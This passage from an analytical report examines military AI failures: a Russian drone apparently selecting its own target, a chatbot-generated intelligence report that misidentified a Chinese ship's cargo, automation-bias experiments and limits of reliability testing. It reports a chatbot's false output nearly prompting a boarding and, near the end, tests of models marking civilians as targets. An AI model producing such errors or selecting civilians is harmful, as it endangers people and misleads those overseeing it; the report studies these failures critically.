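The claim that the drone's software chose the target comes from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. Its main sources were Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and the forensic team that had examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. They concluded that the drone, a mass-produced fixed-wing model called Molniya, had selected its own target at the station, most likely propane tanks.

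The investigators noticed that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and Ukrainian air defenders detected no radio signals from the group. These observations make it very unlikely that someone was steering by radio, but they do not show that the drones selected their targets. As Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* explains in its retelling of the Times article, a drone without an antenna could simply be following a programmed route, as autopilots have done for decades. A pilot could also be controlling it through a fibre-optic cable, which emits no radio signal and needs no antenna. However, a drone controlled this way carries a spool of cable, and the published accounts do not mention one.

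The investigators also found a small computer, the Nvidia Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. Antena 3 reports the argument that a drone following a programmed route would not need such a computer. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called it the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI.

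The computer alone is weaker evidence than this suggests. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), it held images of the terrain that the drone could use to stay on course. Comparing a live camera view with stored images also takes a lot of computing, and a drone could do it without ever choosing a target. Drones whose operators pick the target can carry the same computer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* lists Jetson modules in three other Russian weapons, one of them a cruise missile. Finding a module in the wreckage is therefore a reason to examine its software, but does not show what the software did.

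The code on the unencrypted module is the strongest evidence. Ukrainian officials said it specified the kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. If they described it correctly, the drone could select targets by itself. But the code doesn't necessarily show what the drone did in its last few seconds. A flight log or stored video might, but none of the accounts mentions either. This is presumably why the accounts call propane tanks only the most likely target.

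It is also uncertain whether the code came from the drone that killed the three people. The Times reporters saw the remains of two unexploded drones. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* says these came from earlier attacks, and Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone from 6 July. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* says the computers were in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Tom's Hardware, by contrast, says investigators read modules from both this attack and intact test drones.

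The case for a self-targeting drone is fairly strong if Tom's Hardware is right. If the investigators read only modules from other drones, the case depends on how closely the drone of 6 July resembled them. It flew without radio signals, in a wave of similar drones, over a city where Russia had been testing autonomous targeting since May. Self-targeting would still be likely, but the evidence would be less direct than instructions read from the drone itself.

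Nvidia confirmed that the reporters' photographs showed a Jetson Orin, but it did not confirm what software was on it. The description of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia. They may well be right, but the published accounts do not report that anyone outside Ukraine has checked the code.

Several outlets report Bondar's view that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. In Rzeczpospolita's version, she said it would be the first if the findings were confirmed. Even if she is right, these may not have been the first deaths from self-targeting drones, because Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

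### Target choice, guidance or the decision to launch

The immediate cause of the deaths was the drone's failure to get past a building, a guidance failure that could also have happened to a drone on a programmed route. The drone was probably heading for the kind of object it had been trained to find when it hit a wall. By the investigators' account, the software did not mistake the victims for soldiers or propane tanks.

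The incident is therefore poor evidence that a self-targeting weapon will confuse civilians with combatants, as many people fear. It is even weaker evidence of how often such software picks the wrong object, because the drone never reached whatever it had selected.

Autonomy may still have contributed. A pilot with a working video link might have steered around the building, or turned the drone aside on seeing a young woman running away. It is unclear whether this pilot would have done so. The people who launched the drones had sent them to a petrol station in a city, where an explosion among propane tanks could have killed more people than the one at the wall did.

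Most of the responsibility therefore seems to lie with the decision to launch. Operators sent several armed drones with experimental software into an inhabited area and could not call them back. According to local air-defence officials, the Russian tests in the city had targeted propane tanks and fuel pumps at petrol stations as well as military recruitment centres. A perfectly accurate drone would have carried out the same plan more reliably. It is unclear why the Russians chose these targets.

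Some residents and officials have begun to protect likely targets by putting up plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, and by stringing nets over hundreds of kilometres of road. The sheets would be useless against a drone that flies to fixed coordinates, so the defenders are taking the finding about the code seriously. There seem to be no published results on whether the sheets work.

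### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

The third case involved an intelligence report, and no machine attacked anything. CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to the article, the report circulated through the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces began to plan an operation.

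Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account of how the report came about. An analyst at Special Operations Command received information about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii and put it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

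Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report. They learned that the analyst had used a chatbot and that it had misidentified the material, so they called off the operation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued on its commercial voyage.

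CNN relied on unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Most outlets mention four sources without saying which details each one confirmed. Brittiney V (2026) writes in *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, a personal newsletter, that two sources described the boarding teams, and that one of them and a fifth person described the aircraft. If that is correct, each of the most dramatic details depends on two people.

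CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, so outsiders cannot judge how bad the mistake was. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, though the difference may not matter much. In Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a former senior official describes the government's tools as mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

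Many reports call the error a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement that an AI system makes up. It may have been one, but "misidentified the material" could equally describe a misreading of an ambiguous entry, such as a metal part or a chemical with both civilian and nuclear uses. People make this kind of mistake too. In 2002, CIA analysts concluded that aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were meant for enriching uranium, when they were for artillery rockets. A fair assessment of the chatbot would need to compare it with analysts who work without one.

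### How the report's format hid the error

A standard intelligence report saves its readers from repeating the analyst's work. They recognise the layout and assume that someone has weighed the sources and thought about the conclusion. This was never guaranteed, but an analyst at least had to go through the evidence to write the report. A chatbot can produce the same layout from any text in seconds, whether or not anyone has checked the text.

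The first use of AI created the error, and the second removed the most visible sign of where it came from. Commanders received a document that The Maritime Executive describes as "formatted like any other". If they had received a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, they would probably have asked what it was based on. The NORAD line checks of 1980 had a similar weakness because they shared a format with real attack warnings.

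Combining sources may also have made the report look stronger. A reader who sees public records and intercepted messages supporting the same conclusion will normally assume that each corroborates the other. But if the chatbot drew the connection itself, it is possible that neither source mentioned nuclear components.

None of the published accounts explains what made officials look again. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that it is also unknown what checks were made before the report reached the boarding force. US forces may always re-examine the intelligence before they board a foreign ship, in which case a planned safeguard worked, though rather late, or one officer may have become suspicious by luck. Luck is a real possibility because the officials who spoke to CNN said there was no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before its use in operations.

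CNN's sources also said that analysts were under pressure to produce reports faster and that younger analysts were more inclined to trust the tools. In experiments, psychologists have measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. The sources offered an informed opinion about their colleagues, but no measurements.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which carries a news agency's summary, says US forces came close to boarding the ship. One source said the intelligence report "almost started a war", which is probably too strong. A boarding party would have found no nuclear components, and China would then have had to decide how to respond to an insult rather than an attack. Boarding would still have been dangerous, even if war was unlikely, because armed people boarding a ship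 in the middle of a war can start shooting through a misunderstanding.

The story also became more exaggerated as people repeated it, much as the F-22 story had. TechRadar's headline describes the US Army as about to board a ship carrying "nuclear arms", although the report concerned components. The newsletter's title says the United States "Almost Struck" the ship.

People made the decisions at every stage of this case. The analyst chose to send the report, commanders to act on it and officials to stop. The error still spread because most of them saw only a finished document, but having people involved allowed someone to catch it before the boarding. Nobody could have caught an error by the drone over Zaporizhzhia once it was in the air.

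### Many articles, few witnesses and no count of uses

The many articles about these events can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because articles that repeat the same investigation are not independent evidence. Newspapers in several languages reported the Zaporizhzhia strike, but most of their details came from the Times. The accounts of the Chinese ship are also based on CNN's reporting. Where articles based on the same investigation disagree, as they do about which drone's code the investigators read, the difference may come only from paraphrase.

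None of the cases yields a failure rate, because nobody has published the number of comparable uses. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's AI service, and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. Dividing the one false report by this total would not give a reliable rate, because other errors may not have become public. If there were 20 million prompts, one serious error would be a rate of one in 20 million, but if only one such error in 100 became public, the rate would be one in 200,000.

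Even this range is unreliable, because the analyst may not have used GenAI.mil and most prompts probably have nothing to do with intelligence. It would be better to compare the error with the number of intelligence reports that analysts wrote with a chatbot's help, but that number is not public. One of CNN's sources said that the error was not an isolated case, but did not say how many others there had been.

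Figures from the war in Ukraine are similarly incomplete. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January, according to Hindustan Times. Without the number of attempts, it is unclear whether the guidance had improved or the army was just using it far more often. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told the Times that Ukraine's own tests of fully autonomous drones in occupied Crimea had killed no civilians. He did not say how many drones flew, and Ukraine could hardly inspect the places they hit.

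Striking failures are also much more likely to become public than dull ones. The Navy had to call the Coast Guard and harbour patrol to help the towboat's captain, and the boat collision made a spectacular video. Few people would leak news of a drone boat that stopped in empty water, or of a chatbot that misread an order for tyres. Successful trials also mostly go unreported, unless an organisation wants to advertise them. In April 2025, two months before the towboat capsized, the Navy office buying the boats used LinkedIn to praise a demonstration of their control software as "a major step forward".

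This selection can hide serious failures as well as exaggerate their frequency. Investigators learned what they did about the Russian drones because some failed to explode and their computers were unencrypted. Otherwise, the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia would probably have been attributed to an ordinary drone attack.

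## Experiments and field studies on people who supervise machines

Someone noticed the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship before US forces boarded it, but the crew of the Gettysburg fired before anyone effectively questioned their understanding of what was in the sky. Cases like these cannot show how often a supervisor will catch a machine's error, because nobody can rerun the same events with different people. In a laboratory, psychologists can give many people the same task, make the machine wrong on purpose and count how many go along with it. Their results suggest that supervisors catch some errors but miss many, especially when they are unsure of their own judgement.

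### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two kinds of error that people make when automation bias leads them to accept a machine's output unchecked. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, as the Patriot crew did when they fired at the British Tornado in 2003. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. A Patriot crew would make this error if they assumed there was nothing in the sky because nothing appeared on their screen.

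The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite having evidence that it is more reliable than they are. This can be as dangerous as trusting an unreliable machine.

Both tendencies affect whether a supervisor improves on the machine at all. Suppose that a machine makes a wrong decision with probability w. Its supervisor stops a share c of the wrong decisions but also mistakenly overturns a share f of the right ones. The proportion of decisions that end up wrong is then

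w × (1 - c) + (1 - w) × f

In an invented example, a machine is wrong once in 100 decisions, and its supervisor stops half of the wrong decisions and overturns one in 100 of the right ones. The combined error rate is 0.5% + 0.99% = 1.49%, compared with 1% for the machine alone. To break even, the supervisor would have to stop wrong decisions at 99 times the rate at which they overturn right ones. This calculation counts all errors equally, but a commander might accept several needless delays to prevent one mistaken shootdown.

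### Why quiet hours weaken attention and skill

People who supervise air defences spend most of their time watching for something that does not happen. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Close attention is tiring, and hours without an event give people little reason to keep it up.

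*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) quotes a general who described the problem for Patriot crews as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute the operators have to work out what each track is, what the computer has decided about it and whether they still have time to intervene. Supervisors have to piece this together from the screen, while people who control a system by hand already know most of it because they have been making the decisions themselves.

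Operators also lose their skill at a task when a machine takes it over, because they stop practising it. Yet they are still expected to do it themselves in the most unusual and difficult situations. Hawley points out that pilots who rely heavily on automatic flight controls have the same problem.

Drivers provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Tesla's Autopilot can steer a car, but the driver must stay ready to take over. In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita. Tesla's president at the time had written after a test drive that he kept missing exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. US regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. This count does not give a crash rate, but the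 cases show that people can stop paying attention even when their own lives depend on it.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

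In most rounds, an adviser then offered its own answer, and the participants could keep theirs or switch. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was right.

People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

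But switching is not necessarily a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and people who are almost guessing lose little by deferring to an adviser. The curve therefore shows who relies on AI without showing whether they rely on it too much.

A newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), comes closer to measuring automation bias. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. The study compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

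| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in which people switched to a wrong AI answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds in which people did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The rates in the second row are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. The third row covers only wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes toward it. By this measure, cadets followed wrong advice about one time in 12, and the public more than one time in six.

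Kahn and colleagues probably misread the last row when they treat it as a measure of algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets refuse good advice as often as the public do. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so they should have had about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice. The comparison uses 1,592 rounds, so it seems to include those in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already right. People who sensibly kept that answer would count as having refused good advice.

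The cadets' resistance to bad advice is better supported, but the reason for it is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people. Fewer than half of the cadets invited volunteered to take part.

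### Simulated strikes with random advice

People deferred to a machine far more often in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The first involved 135 university students in a laboratory and the second 423 adults online. The researchers told participants they were directing a drone and showed them pictures of civilians, including children, so they would take the task seriously.

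In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each image marked the people in it as enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participants answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but it could not analyse images at all and disagreed at random in half of the trials.

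When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and the online participants in 67.3%. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1% on their first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed, and the online participants' accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot disagreed at random and the students were usually right at first, so it must have been wrong in roughly seven out of ten disagreements with them.

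The participants had some reason to change their answers. They never learned whether an answer was right, and their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55%. Those who changed their answers had been less confident than those who kept theirs. In the online experiment, participants also believed the robot was better at the task than they were, so it was reasonable for them to defer to it.

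The students' one clue that something was wrong was how often the adviser disagreed with them. It did so in six of 12 trials, whereas a perfect adviser would have disagreed with a typical student in about 28% of trials, or three or four of the 12. The clue was weak because the students did not know their own error rates. The experiments therefore show that uncertain people readily defer to a machine they believe to be competent, but not that they would ignore clear evidence against it.

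These experiments also cannot show that machines influence people more than human advisers do, because they had no human adviser for comparison. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) included one and found almost no difference between the two. In that study, 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a command-and-control simulation with a randomly assigned adviser, either a robot or a human. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war.

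After written advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of these 30 cadets changed again. The groups were so small that the study could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between robot and human advisers. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because someone asked them again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study measures the advisers' influence but cannot show whether the cadets would have caught an error.

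### How the laboratory differs from a command post

The aircraft and drone experiments used advice that was wrong about half the time, so that researchers could observe many errors quickly. A fielded system with that error rate would not stay in use for long. People probably trust a machine more after it has been right hundreds of times. In an earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found more automation bias when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. In this respect, the experiments may underestimate the problem.

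They may overestimate it in other ways. A student looking at a blurred aircraft has no second radar, no flight schedule and no colleague to ask. Military operators may have all three and far more practice, although the example of the Gettysburg's crew shows that they may not use them well.

The effect of time pressure is also uncertain. Horowitz and Kahn's participants followed an AI's advice somewhat more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid the aircraft better. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, reports that some studies found people relied more on automation under time pressure and others found they relied on it less.

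Another limitation is that participants were in no danger. Fear might make people more careful or might make them accept the first answer they are offered, and a survey cannot show which. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to measure how hours of monitoring affect attention. Participants in the aircraft tests never had to act without a prompt, so they could not make errors of omission. These experiments therefore do not show whether a supervisor would notice a silent failure like the one at Dhahran.

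### Hawley on Patriot crews

Hawley's account covers some of what the experiments leave out. Hawley, an Army psychologist, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts to improve crews' vigilance after the 2003 shootdowns. His account is expert observation, without a comparison group of crews who had different training. He had also argued for years against routine use of Patriot's automatic mode, so he is not a neutral judge. But he had described the dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992, 11 years before the shootdowns, so he did not identify them only in hindsight.

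When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Engineers had adapted this mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little risk of confusing a target with a friendly aircraft. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed automatic mode because they could not engage Scuds quickly enough without it. According to Hawley, the Army was so pleased with Patriot after the war that it became complacent. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

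Training taught crews to trust the system. The rest of it concentrated on getting them certified for duty and consisted largely of what an Army board later criticised as "rote drills". Instructors judged crews by whether they carried out the steps correctly, so a crew could pass without understanding how the computer classified a track, and would then have little idea when to doubt it. Hawley thinks this made the operators "brittle" in the same way as the software, because both could handle only situations that someone had prepared them for.

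He therefore objected when the board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had failed to stop the second shootdown. In his view, the crew had done what the Army had trained them to do.

Hawley considers it a myth that more automation means less need for expertise. Supervisors have to understand both the air battle and how the computer interprets it. This takes long practice on difficult cases, but the Army moved people to other jobs before they became fully proficient. He writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of the official rules on human control.

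Hawley goes further and says he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work, because people are so poor at monitoring and intervening. This doubt is less well supported. The failures of badly prepared crews do not show that well-prepared ones would fail too, and the West Point results give some reason to hope they would do better. Hawley does not want to abandon automatic operation, which he thinks is needed to defend against a large missile attack.

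### Testing the remedies

Having a machine explain its advice may not help the person supervising it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make users question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation is therefore most useful if it points the operator to something they can check, such as a height reading from another radar.

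**Confidence displays.** A display that shows how reliable the machine is can help only if it is accurate. In the aircraft tests, the label "extensively tested" was unrelated to whether the advice was right, because the researchers randomised the two separately. Cadets still switched more often with this label (8.5% of rounds) than with the label "still in testing" (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was a reasonable response to what the cadets had been told. It also means a false assurance would mislead them. The labels were fixed, and none of these experiments tested a display that changes with each target.

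**Forced delay.** Holbrook and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and others in which design features that made people think more analytically reduced overtrust in AI advice about healthy meals. They suggest making people deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. This is promising, but Holbrook's participants had already committed to an answer, with as much time as they wanted, before the robot spoke, and most of them still gave way when it disagreed. Delay may also help because new data can arrive while the operator waits. The British board thought waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, though an operator facing a real missile may not have time to wait.

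**Training with deliberate failures.** Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that crews should see the machine fail in exercises, so that they don't stop checking it after a long run of correct results. Hawley recommends "tough cases" for much the same reason. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley calls this progress, but reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Crews may have learned to recognise the failures they had practised without becoming much better at spotting new ones. The Army could check this by training some crews with varied failures and others with the standard course, then testing both on a failure that neither had seen.

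## What testing and accident statistics can establish

If supervisors miss many of a machine's errors, as people did in those experiments, safety depends heavily on how often the machine makes them. Engineers estimate this by testing a system before it enters service and counting its accidents afterwards. Both methods work well for common failures but are much less informative about rare ones, which still matter in a weapon that makes thousands or millions of decisions.

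### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes n trials without a failure. The trials are independent, they resemble actual use, and each has the same unknown probability of failure, p. The probability of n successes in a row is then

(1 - p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this probability to 5%:

(1 - p)ⁿ = 0.05

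n × ln(1 - p) = ln 0.05 ≈ -3

When p is small, ln(1 - p) is very close to -p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of a system that has completed n trials without a failure. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, all n trials would succeed less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far below 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
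|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A missile programme that can afford 30 live shots cannot rule out a failure rate of almost 10% from those shots alone, even if all of them succeed. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or 82 years at 100 a day. If one trial fails, the testers need about 4.7 million in total.

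Patriot batteries may have had more than two million chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft in 2003, so a standard of one error in a million may not be excessive.

### Butler and Finelli on life-critical software

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA engineers, applied this kind of reasoning to aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Regulators want a catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems to be extremely improbable, which they usually take to mean less than one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours of failure-free testing to show this, which would take about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers running in parallel.

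Butler and Finelli considered two ways around the problem. One is to record how the time between failures grows as engineers fix faults, then extrapolate. But extrapolating from one failure every few hundred hours to one every billion hours depends almost entirely on the assumed curve, and checking that curve takes the same infeasible amount of testing.

The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. Modest testing of each version would be enough if the versions failed independently, unlike the F-22's identical navigation units. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, apparently because different programmers find the same parts of a problem hard. Butler and Finelli concluded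 that nobody could establish independence at such low failure rates without an infeasible amount of testing.

Their argument shows that testing alone can't demonstrate this level of reliability, not that software can't achieve it. Confidence therefore has to come partly from other evidence, such as the simplicity of the code or the way engineers developed it. Many weapons don't need to meet an airliner's standard, and testing can show that a weapon meets a one-in-a-thousand requirement if each trial is cheap.

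### Why representative trials matter more than many trials

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble actual use, which is usually the first assumption to fail. Flying F-22s on only one side of the date line would not have tested the crossing, however many flights were made.

The cost of such a gap can be calculated. Let s be the share of actual use that takes place in conditions nobody has tested. In the worst case, the system always fails there, so the most that n clean trials in the other conditions can establish is roughly

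upper bound ≈ (1 - s) × 3/n + s

If s is one in 1,000 and n is three million, the bound is about one in 1,000. It would be about the same after three billion trials, because almost all of it comes from the untested share. A few trials in the missing conditions would be more useful than any number of extra trials elsewhere.

Trials also provide less evidence when they are not independent. Engineers may learn little more from a thousand flights on the same route with the same software than from ten.

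The missing conditions are hard to find because testers may not know that those conditions matter. Patriot's engineers could easily have run a battery for 100 hours, but they did not expect crews to do so.

### Other ways to find rare faults

Simulation is the obvious way to make up for a shortage of trials. A computer can simulate millions of missions, including ones too dangerous to fly, and it would have exposed the F-22's fault if it ran the aircraft's real code on a route across the date line. It would have missed the F-35's frozen landing gear in Alaska unless it modelled water in the hydraulic fluid. Three million simulated missions without a failure also set an upper limit on the failure rate only in the simulator. According to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, live tests of all combat scenarios are not feasible, so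 simulation is necessary, but engineers have to keep comparing it with physical tests. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two validated models of enemy threats available for their operational tests.

In a formal proof, engineers state a property mathematically and show that the code satisfies it for every possible input, so they don't need to sample. An attempt to prove that Patriot's clock error stayed below a hundredth of a second for any running time would have failed and revealed the fault. Proofs take a lot of work, though, and usually cover small programs or selected properties. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof for seL4, an operating system core with only about 8,700 lines of code. A proof also assumes that the specification is right and the hardware works. It would have confirmed that the hypothetical pier gun fired at everything faster than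 40 knots, as specified, and it would not have predicted the failure of NORAD's chip.

Boundary-value testing requires far fewer tests. Testers choose inputs at the edges of a range, such as a longitude of 180°, midnight on New Year's Eve or a counter that is about to overflow. One test at the date line would have been more useful for finding the F-22 fault than a million over Nevada. The method finds faults only at edges that testers recognise, so it would probably have missed the danger in NORAD's line checks, which came from a message format that looked ordinary.

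Engineers can also limit what a system may do while it runs, even if they do not know which fault will occur. They can require a restart every eight hours, reject any navigation reading that implies a speed of 3,000 km per second, or stop a weapon from leaving a set area. These limits do not prevent errors inside the permitted range, such as an attack on the wrong vehicle in the right area. Shutting down a system can also be dangerous. For example, if a jet shuts down its navigation unit because of a suspicious reading, the pilot loses the artificial horizon.

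In a staged release, a few units enter service first, in places where a failure would do little damage. This tests the system in conditions that nobody thought to simulate. The F-22's trip to Japan with tankers alongside was, by accident, a little like a staged release. But 50 aircraft that each fly 60 hours without a failure produce only 3,000 hours, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at one per 1,000 hours. An enemy may also wait until the whole force has the system before using a trick against it.

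### What a software update does to the evidence

Trials test a particular version of the software, so after an update their results are still informative only if there is good reason to think the change cannot affect the behaviour in question. Small changes can have effects elsewhere in the software, as the partial improvement to Patriot's time conversion seems to have had.

Frequent updates therefore limit what statistics can establish. If a fleet flies 10,000 hours a month and receives new software every month, each version flies at most 10,000 hours, and its record alone cannot bring the upper bound on its failure rate below about three failures per 10,000 hours.

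The F-35 shows how hard this can be. Engineers moved the fighter's existing functions to new computer hardware, which in principle added nothing to test. DOT&E nevertheless judged the latest software for the new hardware unsuitable for dedicated operational testing. For most of fiscal year 2025, the software for the old hardware was also largely unusable for further testing because it was unstable and had newly discovered deficiencies.

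### Learned systems

Several of these remedies are weaker for software that learns from examples, because nobody can write a complete specification for it. An engineer can state exactly what a longitude calculation should produce, but no one can state for every possible image whether it shows an enemy tank, so developers use thousands of labelled pictures instead. Engineers therefore have no full definition of a correct answer to prove the software against, and testers don't know where the boundaries between cases are.

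Benchmarks fill in small parts of the missing specification. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests language models against military legal doctrine, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) offers a proof of concept for measuring legal and moral risks in models' military decisions. These tests can reveal a model's errors on the questions they include, but a model that answers those correctly may still fail on others.

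Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system learned from and the conditions in which it is used. Even a slight shift can make a system less accurate. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing image classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set than on the original.

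The effect can also vary widely between regions. For WILDS, a 2021 benchmark, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained a model to recognise 62 kinds of building and land use in satellite images, then tested it on images from later years. It was right about 53% of the time overall, but only 32% of the time in the worst region. A user in that region could not have learned this from the overall figure.

More data helps only if it covers the conditions of use. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports on a company's plan to train drone targeting models on the footage. Half a million hours is 57 years of video, but it all comes from one war. A model trained on it may learn much more about Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields than about a desert or a jungle.

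In war, an enemy also tries to make conditions differ from those in testing. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a US trial in which engineers spent six days training a system to detect approaching Marines. The Marines then tried to reach it undetected. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, one dressed up as a fir tree, and the system detected none of them. This is an anecdote about one early system, but even a classifier with an error rate of one in a million on random pictures will fail every time if the enemy finds a picture it gets wrong and keeps showing it.

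### Vals AI's tests of models that choose targets

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, which the San Francisco company published on 17 November 2026, describes experiments on whether commercial AI models would help to select targets. The company tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

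In the first experiment, researchers built a virtual battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists and ambulances. They saved frames from almost 200 camera positions on three kinds of drone and asked the models to mark targets. In the second, models surveyed a battlefield and reported whether people were visible. Each time a model reported people, a strike followed, and the researchers then showed the model pictures of the casualties. The third experiment used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex.

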